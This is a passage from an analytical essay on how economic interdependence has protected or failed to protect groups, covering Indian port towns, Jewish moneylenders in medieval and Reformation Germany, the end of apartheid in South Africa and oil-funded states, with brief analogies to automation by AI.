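Some customs kept Hindus and Muslims in different lines of work. Craftsmen often took apprentices only from their own community. In some ports, Hindus who sailed overseas risked losing their caste under a rule called *kaala paani* ("black water"). People in Gujarat began to observe this rule widely only when Muslim dominance of shipping was declining, so they may have adopted it to keep the groups from competing. New occupations could also replace old ones. Surat, once the main Mughal port for pilgrims to Mecca, later became a center for cutting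 diamonds and weaving silver thread. Jha (2008), in *Trade, institutions and religious tolerance*, notes that Muslims did almost all of this work, while Hindus and Jains handled other stages of production.

The best-organized group was the Bohras, a Muslim community whose name comes from a word for trading and whose ancestors were Gujarati Hindus who converted in the eleventh century. Their religious leader, the *da'i*, has great authority over their working lives. One Bohra remembered that his brother in Mombasa asked permission to sell food instead of hardware. The *da'i* told him to stay in hardware, and he did. Bohras tend to choose trades that upper-caste Hindus traditionally avoided, and they pay for clinics and disaster relief that also help people outside the community. When one Bohra tried to rent an apartment in a mostly non-Muslim part of Surat, the owners turned him away because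 he was Muslim, then welcomed him when he said he was a Bohra.

Hindus and Muslims also formed joint organizations. In Gujarat and Malabar, merchant guilds and mixed associations organized boycotts and petitions when someone powerful threatened members of one religion. Muslim merchants shared the gains from trade directly by paying for water projects and even Hindu temples.

Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from Surat, developed very differently. A Muslim ruler founded it in 1411 as a capital, and its Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the court's favor. The city had guilds too, but its religious groups and castes lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. During riots across Gujarat in 2002, more than 324 people died in Ahmadabad over 24 days of violence, while a newspaper later called Surat an "oasis of peace." Muslims made up about an eighth of the population in both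 cities. In *Unfinished Business* (2013), Jha found that Gujarati towns with close votes in the previous state election were more likely to have riots in 2002, but that the effect was weaker in medieval ports.

### Institutions or continued need?

Jha has no measure of institutions for each town, so the riot data are only indirect evidence that institutions kept the peace. Jha infers their effect by ruling out other explanations, such as wealth and modern shipping. The institutions also varied a good deal. Jha found no evidence of mixed merchant associations in the medieval ports of the southeast coast, where Muslims lived more separately but gave money to Hindu temples and formed joint ventures.

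Some of Jha's findings do suggest that local arrangements kept the peace. If so, they should have mattered most where Muslims could not rely on the state, and the ports' advantage was larger there. For each century less of Muslim rule before 1707, a medieval port's chance of having a riot between 1850 and 1950 fell by about 8 percentage points relative to other towns. After independence, the ports' advantage was greatest as elections approached, particularly in states with little party competition, where politicians had less reason to protect minorities.

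In a 2005 survey of 14,820 urban households, Muslims in districts with a medieval port as their headquarters were about as wealthy as their neighbors, and were 7 percentage points less likely than other urban Muslims to report a lot of conflict nearby. They were also as willing as non-Muslims to have their children vaccinated against polio, despite a rumor that the vaccine was meant to sterilize Muslim boys. Muslims elsewhere were more likely to refuse. But the survey identifies households only by district, so some of these households were outside the old ports.

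There are also reasons to be cautious about any study that links a place's distant past to its present. Neighboring places resemble each other for many reasons, so a pattern on an old map can match a modern one by accident. What We Owe the Future's *Persistence a critical review* (2023) discusses Jha's study alongside others that trace mistrust in Africa to the slave trade and attitudes to women to the plough. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for accidental matches to 25 studies in leading journals. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) raises a similar concern about how certain such results appear. The difference Jha found between ports and other towns remains when he compares towns within provinces and near the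 coast, which answers part of this criticism.

Even if institutions kept the peace, some did so by giving Hindus and Muslims new reasons to need each other. A Hindu diamond merchant in Surat who depended on Muslim cutters had a practical reason to want them to stay, even though no one needed Muslims for access to Mecca's market any more. In the 2005 survey, Muslims made up about 18% of the population in the port districts but close to 40% of small traders. Tolerance clearly outlasted the trade advantage that had encouraged it, but neither group disappeared or became useless to the other. European ships replaced one service that Muslims provided, and Muslims could still move into other work such as diamond cutting, but full automation would leave humans no such work.

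Peace can also break down when groups stop complementing each other and start to compete. In sub-Saharan Africa, herders used to bring their animals onto farmland after the harvest, and the animals ate the stubble and left manure. Jha cites research by McGuirk and Nunn, who found that climate shocks have led herders to arrive before the harvest, which has increased conflict between herders and farmers.

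## Jewish moneylenders in German towns before and after the Reformation

Muslims in the Indian ports found other useful work after Europeans took over their shipping. Jewish moneylenders in Germany had a harder time, because some of their neighbors began lending money too. Their history also includes the Black Death, so it shows both how much being needed protects people in a crisis and what happens when a substitute appears.

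German towns tolerated Jews but did not share power with them. Jews lived in a town because its ruler or council let them, often in return for special taxes, and whoever had admitted them could expel them. They made up about 6% of the population in a typical town, rarely had any say in its government and could not legally bear arms. We can therefore learn little from their history about how groups come to divide power. But it comes close to isolating the effect of usefulness, because these communities had little else to protect them. In the earlier bargaining inequality, the damage and expense of fighting them would be near zero.

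Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, trace the Jewish advantage in lending to higher literacy and to the Catholic ban on usury, which then meant any lending at interest. The ban did not fully apply to Jews. In 1215 a Church council forbade them to charge "immoderate" interest, which implicitly allowed moderate interest, and the theologian Thomas Aquinas defended the exception as a way to avoid a greater evil. In the article's 2018 working paper version, Becker and Pascali counted the Jewish occupations that an encyclopedia of German Jewish communities lists for 1350 to 1519. Moneylending and insurance made up 71% of the entries, and trade 8%.

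Such records probably make moneylending look more common among Jews than it was, since rich lenders left more documents than poor tailors. Mosaic's *Setting the Record Straight about Jews and Usury in the Middle Ages* (2020) summarizes the historian Julie Mell's argument that scholars have mistaken a few wealthy lenders for whole communities, along with Pinchas Roth's criticism that Mell neglects rabbinic writings. Jewish lenders mattered to many towns but never had a monopoly, because Christians also lent. Italian bankers known as Lombards had licenses to lend in some Rhineland towns, and many other people charged interest secretly.

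### Blame and need during the Black Death

The plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed about 40% of Europe's population within five years. In September 1348, interrogators at Chillon Castle in Switzerland tortured Jews into confessing that they had poisoned wells, and the rumor spread along the Rhine. That same month, Pope Clement VI objected that Jews were dying of the plague too, but few towns seem to have listened.

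*Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) covers the 124 towns in Western Europe that had a Jewish community in 1347 and for which an estimate of plague deaths survives. Christians killed or expelled Jews in 58 of them (47%). Of those 58 towns, 45 had a pogrom but no expulsion, and in 19 of the 45 the attackers killed the entire community.

A deadlier plague could raise or lower this risk. If people blamed Jews for the plague, more deaths would make them angrier. But with trade and credit collapsing, each surviving lender, merchant or taxpayer could also become more valuable. Jedwab and colleagues expect persecution where the blame outweighs the economic need.

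They found that persecution was rarer where mortality was higher. Each additional 10 percentage points of mortality lowered the chance of a persecution by about 9 percentage points. The estimated chance was 65% in a town that lost a fifth of its people, 47% in one that lost two fifths and 29% in one that lost three fifths. These estimates assume a straight-line relationship, which simplifies the pattern somewhat, because the risk first rose to about 80% at 16% mortality and then fell.

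How many people died in a town depended largely on luck. Venice lost 60% of its population and Milan 15%. The towns that later suffered most had been no more or less violent towards Jews before 1347 than other towns. The result stays the same without the quarter of towns where mortality was highest, so a shortage of people to organize pogroms in the worst-hit towns doesn't seem to explain it.

Geography is a bigger problem. The plague was deadliest early on and in the southeast, while the well-poisoning rumor started almost a year later and spread north. Towns that caught the plague late therefore tended to have fewer deaths, and the accusation had more time to reach them. The effect falls from 9 points to about 5 when Jedwab and colleagues allow for a town's distance from the Rhine, or from the first towns to receive letters warning of a Jewish plot. It falls just as much when they include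 all their other information about the towns. They find larger effects when they use only the differences in mortality due to the plague's arrival date, or to a town's connections to the Sicilian port where the plague landed. But the arrival date also determined whether the rumor had already reached a town. High mortality probably did protect Jews, though perhaps only half as much as the main estimate suggests.

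### Useful and hated

If need explains the pattern, the pattern should be clearest where Jews did work that others could not easily do. In the 51 towns with evidence of Jewish moneylending, each additional 10 percentage points of mortality lowered the risk by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 elsewhere. Where two medieval trade routes crossed, the reduction was 18 points instead of 9. Merchants on inland routes relied on Jewish credit, while those who traded by sea had other ways to borrow.

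These numbers measure how quickly the danger fell as the plague got worse, not how safe a town was. Lending towns started out much more dangerous. At the average mortality of 39%, the estimates imply they were still about 29 percentage points more likely than other towns to persecute Jews, and they became safer than other towns only where more than three quarters of the population died. Lenders were valuable, but people resented them, and a debtor who got rid of a lender might never have to repay.

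The evidence about Christian competitors is also ambiguous. In towns near Florence, Venice and other centers of Christian banking, higher mortality brought Jews no extra protection. Jedwab and colleagues infer that Jews were easier to replace there. But by the same estimates, these towns had almost no persecutions at any level of mortality, so a greater need for Jews could hardly have reduced the danger to them.

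Who needed the lenders also affected whether a Jewish community survived. Strasbourg's council wanted to protect the city's Jews, who were important to its economy, and argued that nobody should kill them on hearsay. Many artisans and guild members saw Jews as competitors. They and the nobility turned against the council, and after its overthrow one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community. In Regensburg, where Jews lent on a large scale to princes, clergy and merchants, the community survived. In Toulon, in southern France, Jews had a small political role, and eleven of them attended a town assembly of 155 people in 1285. This did not protect the community in April 1348, when a mob pillaged the Jews' street and killed 40 of them.

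Being needed therefore lowered the risk of persecution but did not remove it. Even in a town that lost two fifths of its people, the chance of a persecution was close to one in two. The plague only partly fits the conclusion from the Indian ports that a crisis makes violence more likely because desperate people care less about future trade. It set off the largest massacres of Jews before the Holocaust, but the towns with the highest death rates were less likely to take part.

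Some towns regretted the killings. Jews were living in Nuremberg again soon after the plague, and other towns offered tax breaks to attract them. After 1400, relative to their earlier size, towns that had persecuted their Jews were about a fifth smaller than other towns with Jewish communities. Jedwab and colleagues warn that the persecutions may not have caused the difference.

The protection did not last. The effect of plague mortality was about half as large in the rest of the fourteenth century and then disappeared. According to COJS's *German Lands*, a short history of Jewish settlement there, large numbers of Jews had left their old homes by the early sixteenth century, including those in Regensburg. Friars had preached against them, and a growing class of Christian townspeople had pushed for restrictions and expulsions. The Catholic ban on usury was still in force throughout this period.

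### When Christians could lend too

Martin Luther began the Protestant Reformation in 1517, and by 1546 just over half of the German cities that Becker and Pascali studied had Protestant rulers. Luther disliked lending at interest but accepted it in practice, and the reformer John Calvin defended it. Protestants also promoted schooling, which gave more Christians the skills to run a lending business. The Catholic Church hardened its position and compared usury to murder. Lending by Christians therefore became more acceptable in Protestant cities but not in nearby Catholic ones.

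An invented example shows why this could be dangerous. Suppose townspeople owe Jewish lenders 300, and being able to borrow from them is worth 20 a year. At 5% interest, that access is worth 400, so the town would lose 100 by expelling the lenders to escape the debt. Now suppose Christians begin to offer loans that are nearly as good. Access to the Jewish lenders is now worth only 5 a year more than the alternative, or 100 in total, so the town gains 200 by expelling them. The Christian lenders gain even more, because they lose a competitor. Lending fails Jha's conditions for lasting tolerance, since debtors can seize a loan by refusing to repay it and other people can learn to lend.

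Becker and Pascali tested this with records from 1,298 cities between 1300 and 1700. For each city and century, they noted whether anyone had killed or expelled Jews there, which happened in about 13% of cases. After 1500, persecution became 5.2 percentage points more common in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones.

| Cities | Average chance of a persecution in a century | Shift towards Protestant cities after 1500 |
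|---|---|---|
| All 1,298 | 12.9% | 5.2 points |
| With Jewish lending before 1500 | 27.5% | 14.7 points |
| Without evidence of such lending | 8.0% | 1.7 points (could be chance) |
| With evidence of specialization in trade before 1500 | 20.6% | 14.9 points |
| Without such evidence | 10.9% | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

Almost all of the shift came from cities where Jews had already been lenders. This is partly because these cities had far more persecutions to begin with, which left more room for change. But the shift was also proportionally larger, at about half of the average persecution rate in lending cities and a fifth in the others. The figures for trade are a useful check because trading cities needed more credit, and information about their specialization comes from general town histories, whereas information about Jewish lending may survive mainly because a pogrom led someone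 to write about it.

Violence was declining overall, which the word "shift" obscures. In trading cities with Jewish lenders, the share that had a persecution in a given century rose from about 30% to 40% where the ruler became Protestant, and fell from 40% to 10% where the ruler stayed Catholic. Most of this divergence came from Catholic cities becoming safer. If the economic explanation is right, the arrival of Christian lenders harmed Jews in Protestant cities mostly by preventing a decline in persecution that would otherwise have happened.

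Anti-Jewish publishing changed in the same direction. Becker and Pascali trained a program to recognize anti-Jewish titles and applied it to more than 88,000 books printed between 1450 and 1600. The number of these titles roughly quadrupled in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, or about tripled after adjusting for the fact that Protestants were printing more of everything. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on about a hundred printing cities and at most a few hundred anti-Jewish books. Most of this shift also came from cities where Jews had previously lent money.

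### Was it competition or Luther?

Protestant cities might instead have become more violent because people there listened to Luther, who hated Jews. In *On the Jews and Their Lies* (1543), he urged rulers to burn synagogues, destroy Jewish homes, ban Jews from lending, confiscate their money and finally expel them.

Becker and Pascali have two main replies. First, Luther wanted to expel all Jews, whatever their work, so his influence alone should have increased persecution in cities without lenders too, but it barely changed there. They admit that his readers may have been angriest at moneylenders, whom he attacked repeatedly. Second, they compare Luther with Calvin, who was friendlier to lending at interest and less openly hostile to Jews. If preaching had caused the violence, the violence should have increased most under Lutheran rulers. It generally increased more under Calvinist ones,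 as the competition theory predicts, although the difference was rarely large enough to rule out chance.

They also considered whether schools, wars or city size could explain the change. The main estimate stayed between 4.9 and 5.1 points when they allowed for each. Protestant and Catholic cities had followed similar trends before 1500.

The timing of the violence is harder to establish because the data are by century, so an expulsion in 1505 counts as happening after the Reformation. The book titles have dates, but the share of hostile books became generally higher in Protestant cities only from the 1540s, the decade of Luther's treatise. That fits the religious explanation at least as well as the economic one. Becker and Pascali also do not directly measure how many Christians entered lending in each city. Their best evidence that the Jewish role in lending declined is a Prussian census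 of 1882, in which Jews had a smaller share of banking and finance in Protestant areas than in Catholic ones.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a pogrom from brief and sometimes unclear entries in reference works. Joseph Francis, a critic of Voigtländer and Voth, changed about 8% of their classifications of Black Death pogroms. In *Persistence Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) report that the link they found between those pogroms and antisemitism in the 1920s and 1930s holds after his changes. Errors on that scale probably would not erase the large difference between lending cities and others, but they could matter for the smaller average shift of 5 points.

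Competition and religious hatred could also have worked together, since people who no longer needed Jewish lenders had less reason to resist Luther's demands. The shift was concentrated in lending cities, which is hard to explain without competition, so the arrival of substitute lenders probably did raise the danger. Jewish lenders were still useful, but as in the invented example, it may have been enough that others could do the work almost as well. AI could similarly weaken people's position before full automation, while their work still had some value.

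In Brandenburg, the region around Berlin, several dangers combined. Brechenmacher's *Streng reglementierte Einwanderung* ("strictly regulated immigration") describes how its ruler, Joachim II, admitted Jews from 1539 after earlier expulsions. After he died, the authorities falsely accused his Jewish financier, Lippold, of murdering him. In 1573 they executed Lippold and expelled the other Jews. German History in Documents and Images, a collection of translated sources, links the expulsion to the region's turn to Lutheranism and notes that landowners and courtiers in debt to Jewish financiers often found such expulsions convenient. In 1671 a later ruler, Frederick William, let fifty Jewish families settle on strict terms because he wanted to rebuild the economy after the Thirty Years' War. Christian merchants often opposed their presence.

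## Labor in South Africa's settlement of 1994

Jewish lenders lost much of their protection when other people learned to do their work. Nobody could replace Black South Africans, yet for most of the twentieth century they had no vote and little bargaining power. Under apartheid, the system of racial rule that the National Party built after taking power in 1948, they dug the gold, worked the farms and staffed the factories. The CIA's *South Africa* (1986), a memo on the chances of a general strike, put them at 70% of the workforce. Minerals brought in 76% of export earnings, and the CIA's analysts thought whites probably could not keep up production alone.

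In *Un camino insurgente a la democracia*, Elisabeth Wood (2001) notes that African miners' real wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911, although their productivity had grown enormously. In 1994 they voted in the country's first election open to all adults. The economy had depended on their labor throughout, so that dependence alone cannot explain why they gained the vote.

### Why scarce labor can make people less free

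In farming societies, a shortage of workers has often led to serfdom or slavery. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) begins with Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers with estates. But Russia had so much empty land that an estate was worth little without people to work it. Peasants who could start their own farms would not work for a landlord for less than they could earn on them, and landlords competed for the few who were willing. The soldiers could live off their estates only if peasants could not leave, so the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

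Domar concluded from this that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, and few landlords. Politics decides which two a country gets, and Domar admitted that his model did not explain the politics. The model also did little to explain why serfdom did not return to England when labor became scarce after the Black Death. He suggested that landowners could not agree, because those who had lost the most peasants hoped to attract peasants from other landowners.

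Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which scarce labor can have either effect. An employer decides how much to spend on "guns," meaning guards, confiscated papers, friendly courts and other means of force. A worker may refuse the job, but suffers a punishment before getting away. Suppose a worker could earn 50 elsewhere and the punishment is equivalent to losing 20. The employer then needs to offer a deal worth only 30.

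In the model, employers pay wages only when the work succeeds. A threat that lowers this wage by 20 saves the employer 10 on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 18 if the worker succeeds nine times out of ten. Employers who want more effort therefore gain more from coercion.

A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, so employers want more effort and use more force. The shortage also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, which makes effort more expensive to obtain, so employers settle for less of it and use less force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that scarcity increases coercion if and only if it directly raises the price of the product by more than it raises the workers' outside options. A nearby town that hires runaways improves those options a great deal, but running away is worth much less if the next employer is likely to use force too.

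Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested this on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, landlords coerced peasants more where labor was scarcer relative to land, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Studying a single serf society let them hold many political differences constant, but it also means their result cannot show why some societies had no serfs.

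South Africa had rich mines and few willing workers, and its governments removed Africans' alternatives to working for whites. Laws of 1913 and 1936 left Africans with about 13% of the land. The pass laws let Africans live in a city only with a permit that depended on an employer. Anyone who lost a job could also lose the permit, and the police could then send them to a crowded rural reserve. The gold mines recruited together, so they did not bid against each other for workers.

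The earlier bargaining example shows what such laws achieve. A and B made 100 together, A could make 20 alone, and they split the 100 so that A got 60 and B got 40. If A can also make B lose 20 for refusing to cooperate, A gets 70 and B gets 30, even though A needs B as much as before.

### Learning to stop work together

In early 1973 more than 60,000 workers, and by some reports 100,000, walked out of textile mills, municipal services and other workplaces in and around Durban. Maré explains in *Half a century later* that the law did not count Black Africans as employees and gave them no right to form recognized unions. The strikers had few official leaders for the police to arrest, and the government responded fairly mildly.

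Geoffrey Wood (1989), in *Strikes and Stayaways in Relation to Political Developments in South Africa 1970-1987*, found two waves of strikes. The first peaked in 1973 and 1974. Prices were rising quickly in 1973, but strikes increased far more than inflation would suggest. This wave had died down by 1977, after the government crushed an uprising that began among schoolchildren in Soweto. The second wave reached a record in 1987.

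In 1979 the government accepted a commission's advice to let Black workers join legally recognized unions. It hoped that registered unions would be easier to control, but workers used their new legal standing to organize. According to the CIA, Black union membership grew from 500,000 in 1982 to a million in 1986. The largest federation, the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), was founded in 1985, and its biggest member was the National Union of Mineworkers. Black miners had gone almost four decades without a significant union after police broke a strike in 1946, killing 12 people.

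Strikes grew with the unions. The South African Labour Bulletin obtained official figures showing 394 strikes by 141,571 workers in 1982, and considered these an undercount. On May Day 1986, about 1.5 million people stayed away from work. EBSCO's *South African Black Workers Strike* reports that 250,000 miners stopped work that October to mourn the victims of a mining disaster, and that thousands of workers in other industries joined them. In September 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Black Unions Lead Fight Against Apartheid* reported that the country had already lost over four times as many workdays to strikes that year as in all of 1986, not counting the miners' strike in August. Time's *South Africa Fighting On* estimated that two to three million people stayed away from jobs and classrooms for three days in June 1988.

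Workplaces became political partly because the government had closed other channels. A mining executive told Elisabeth Wood that the state could outlaw an organization but not the workers.

Even so, workers' ability to withhold their labor was tightly limited. CIA analysts thought a national strike of more than a week was highly unlikely. About 30% of Black workers were unemployed, so companies could fire and replace strikers. Unions had almost no strike funds, and soldiers could seal off the townships, the segregated districts where Black workers lived, and keep food out. Black groups had called some 30 general strikes in four decades, but the well-supported ones had rarely lasted more than two days. The government had also broken four earlier waves of Black union organizing.

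Employers depended on Black workers as a group but could usually replace any one of them. During the May Day stayaway at the Phalaborwa copper mine, white employees tried and failed to keep production going, and a white supervisor died using an unfamiliar machine. If only a few of the mine's Black workers had stayed home, the company could have replaced them with unemployed people. Being needed gives people power only if they can withdraw their labor together, which is why unions mattered so much in South Africa.

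The strike of August 1987 tested how long the miners could hold out. *NUM strengthened by strike* counts some 340,000 strikers at 47 mines, about 65% of the Black workforce on the gold and coal mines. After three weeks the companies had dismissed tens of thousands of miners, and the union ended the strike without the raise it wanted. Yet a senior executive later told Wood that the strike had cost the mining companies $150 million and that they had learned from it to look for agreements both sides could accept.

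### How unrest changed what business wanted

Employers had good reasons to support apartheid. Wood, in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), uses the term "oligarchic societies" for countries where the rich depend on state force to keep labor cheap. Elites everywhere may fear that a poor majority will tax them. In an oligarchic society they also fear losing the laws that supply them with workers, so they support an authoritarian government even when they dislike many of its policies.

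Wood argues that sustained unrest broke this alliance in two ways. It produced leaders whose cooperation was needed to end the conflict, so the government eventually had to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement it had banned in 1960. It also made apartheid so expensive that business leaders came to prefer a compromise and pressed the government to make one.

The economic damage is easy to see. Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* compared the years of the heaviest international sanctions with the years before and after.

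| Average per year | Eight years before | Sanctions, 1985–93 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment | 0.2% | −2.6% | 5.0% |
| Growth of capital per worker | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Growth of output per worker | 2.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

Before 1985 foreign capital flowed into South Africa at about 2% of national income a year, and during the sanctions it flowed out at about the same rate. Of the 350 to 400 American companies with direct investments there in early 1984, only 136 remained by mid-1988. Investment averaged about a quarter less than if the earlier trend had continued.

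Coulibaly attributes much of this to financial isolation, but strikes and riots were disrupting the economy in the same years. Wood dates the fall in private investment to the 1970s, with a short recovery around 1980 when the price of gold rose. She cites a study by James Heintz, who found that the increase in strikes and political detentions accounted for most of the decline in investment between 1971 and 1992. Another study she cites found that foreign governments tightened sanctions as more Black workers went on strike. If so, the unrest indirectly caused some of the harm from sanctions.

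Business leaders began to act in January 1985, when all the main employers' organizations, including the conservative Afrikaner ones, called for common citizenship and an end to the pass laws. In September executives from some of the largest companies flew to Zambia to meet the banned ANC in secret. Other business leaders later set up an organization to build trust between the two sides, and it served as the secretariat for the negotiations.

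Employers could give up coercion partly because high unemployment made it cheaper to accept free labor. Domar had predicted that forced labor would serve little purpose in a crowded country, where free workers cost little more than slaves. South African wages had not fallen that low, but unemployment, which also made long strikes hard, could now do some of what the pass laws had done.

Wood finds a similar change in El Salvador, where a peasant insurgency made the coffee estates less profitable and rich families moved their money into shops and services that did not depend on forced labor. Coffee production fell by 16% during the 1980s while it rose in Guatemala, Honduras and Costa Rica, so world prices cannot explain the fall. El Salvador and South Africa differed in most other respects, which is why Wood attributes their shared outcome to the unrest.

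However, two successes cannot show how often such unrest fails. Wood also interviewed the South African executives between 1997 and 1999, when they had good reason to remember themselves as early supporters of democracy. In June 1986, by contrast, CIA analysts thought that the unrest had so far had little direct effect on whites' finances, and that a long general strike would make most Afrikaners rally around the government.

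### Sanctions, the Cold War and other explanations

Sanctions probably mattered less than those who campaigned for them believed. According to the CIA, by 1986 they had reduced exports of fruit, coal and gold coins but had not affected most trade. *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999) concludes that their part in ending apartheid was "probably very small," since the economic damage was limited and several years passed before the government changed course. Their main effect may have been psychological. The withdrawal of foreign loans did more harm than the trade bans. By 1985 loans made up over 60% of the country's foreign liabilities, and 70% of those loans were due within a year.

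The end of the Cold War is a stronger explanation, at least for the timing. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990, less than three months after the Berlin Wall fell. The collapse of communism in Europe made it harder for white hardliners to present themselves as a defense against Moscow, and made an ANC government less likely to nationalize the mines. But the end of the Cold War cannot explain why, in 1985, executives met the ANC and officials began regular talks with its imprisoned leader, Nelson Mandela.

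Population growth also put pressure on the government. Whites fell from about a fifth of the population in 1951 to 11% in 1996. That left too few to fill the skilled jobs, the civil service and the army, which some white conscripts were refusing to join. The country became more dependent on the rest of the population, which supports the argument from need, but the trend was too slow to explain much about why the change came in 1990.

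Leadership probably affected the date too. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, had allowed secret talks but would not admit to them, and resigned in 1989 after a stroke. A healthier Botha might have delayed the settlement by years. De Klerk had a reputation as a conservative, so his convictions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most plausibly, Black workers and township residents made the old system too hard to sustain, and events in Moscow and Botha's stroke helped determine when it ended.

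### What each side gave and got

By the time serious negotiations began, each side needed something that only the other could provide. The ANC could deliver votes, industrial peace and an end to sanctions. Whites held most of the capital and skills, and ran the army and the civil service, which a new government could not replace quickly. The ANC was almost certain to win a free election, so the National Party was negotiating protections for a minority that would soon lose power.

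The National Party failed to win a permanent veto for whites, but it got a share of office for the first five years. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in parliament could claim a place in the cabinet, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party won 82 seats in 1994, just enough to make de Klerk a deputy to President Mandela.

The interim constitution of 1993 also let civil servants keep their jobs and protected their pensions. In 1992 the Communist leader Joe Slovo had proposed "sunset clauses," temporary concessions meant to keep white officials from sabotaging the transition.

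Property owners got the most lasting protection. The ANC had dropped nationalization from its program by 1992, and both the interim constitution and the final one of 1996 let the state expropriate property only in limited circumstances and with compensation. In return, business accepted policies to bring Black South Africans into ownership and management. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) treats this exchange between the white economic elite and the new political leaders as one of four bargains within the settlement, another of which held together the ANC's competing factions.

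Such protection for the old elite is common in new democracies. Daily Maverick discusses a book by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, who use the term "elite-biased democracy" for free elections combined with rules that protect those who prospered under the dictatorship. The label fits South Africa only partly, because workers also gained a good deal. The final constitution includes a right to strike, and a few months after the election the government gave unions and employers seats in a new council on economic policy.

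### After the National Party left the government

In May 1996, a day after the constitutional assembly adopted a final constitution without compulsory power-sharing, de Klerk announced that his party would leave the cabinet, which it did by the end of June. The party had given up control of the army and the state, so it had little left to withhold, and the government carried on without it. The party's successor won less than 2% of the vote in 2004 and dissolved the following year. The guarantees for officials also mattered less over time, as many white civil servants took severance payments and left.

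The protection of property lasted much longer. In 2021 the ANC tried to amend the constitution to allow expropriation without compensation, but fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. A law signed in 2025 lets the state pay nothing in some cases, but the constitution's property clause remains, partly because owners of capital can still withdraw it. Wood argues that business accepted democracy partly because the threat of capital flight would restrain any future government. The new government still needed the capital of white-owned companies after white voters lost control of the state.

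Industrial conflict eased for a time. The Mail & Guardian reported that South Africa lost about 650,000 workdays to strikes in 1997, the fewest since 1990. Growth also recovered, according to Coulibaly's figures, so both business and the government had reason to keep the bargain.

Later the economy needed fewer of the workers who had helped win the vote. The gold mines employed about half a million people in 1987 and around 100,000 three decades later, as the richest deposits ran out and costs rose. In recent years about a third of the labor force has been unemployed. People without jobs can still vote, even though they cannot strike. In 2024 voters denied the ANC a majority for the first time, and it had to share the cabinet again.

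## Taxes and the oil states that can do without them

South African business kept its property after 1994 partly because it could take its capital abroad. A similar threat helps explain why some kings began to consult the people they taxed. English kings could not pay for long wars out of their own estates, so from the thirteenth century they called assemblies to approve taxes, and those who attended wanted something in return. Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years from 1629, until a war against the Scots cost more than he could raise alone. The Parliament he then had to call abolished a levy he had imposed without its consent and required a new Parliament at least every three years. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to raise taxes without Parliament's agreement.

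Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, explain why a ruler might accept such terms. People pay taxes more willingly if the government follows policies they like, and those with more mobile assets can get a better bargain. Suppose a king wants money for a war from a landowner and a wool merchant, who both oppose it. The landowner cannot hide his fields, so the king can take 30 from him whether or not he agrees to peace, which leaves the landowner nothing to bargain with. If the king demands 30 from the merchant, the merchant ships his wool from a foreign port and the king gets nothing. But the merchant will pay 20 if the king makes peace, and the king will agree if the war is worth less than 20 to him.

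Bates and Lien were thinking of the rise of Western Europe's parliaments, and their model may also help explain why those parliaments represented so few people. A ruler has to bargain with the people who can escape a tax, who are fewer than those who pay it. Most people who paid duties on beer and salt in eighteenth-century England had no vote.

### What oil changes

A rentier state gets its income mainly from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the modern idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with foreign oil income could grow without taxing its citizens, and could bribe or coerce its opponents. Later scholars reversed an old slogan and spoke of "no representation without taxation."

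In the earlier bargaining example, though, oil alone would not reduce B's income. A and B made 100 a year together, A could make 20 alone, and B got 40. Suppose A also has an oil well that pays 200 a year with or without B. Together they have 300 and A alone has 220, so B still adds 80 and still gets 40. But oil weakens B indirectly. A can hold out longer in a dispute and hire more soldiers, and may no longer think B's contribution is worth sharing power for.

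Ross (2001) describes similar mechanisms in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* Oil lets a government keep taxes low, buy support with public spending, and pay for police and troops. Oil-based growth may also fail to bring the social changes that usually encourage democracy. Not every specialist accepts the tax argument. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for their spending. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

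### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The results implied that relying on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Angola lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger in poor countries. A new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Food exports, which employ more people and bring the state less money, did not lower the score.

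Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Comparing each country only with itself over time is one way to deal with this, and Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in such a comparison. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this their main objection and collected data going back to 1800. Among the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined, more resource income went with less democracy in eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern, and Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

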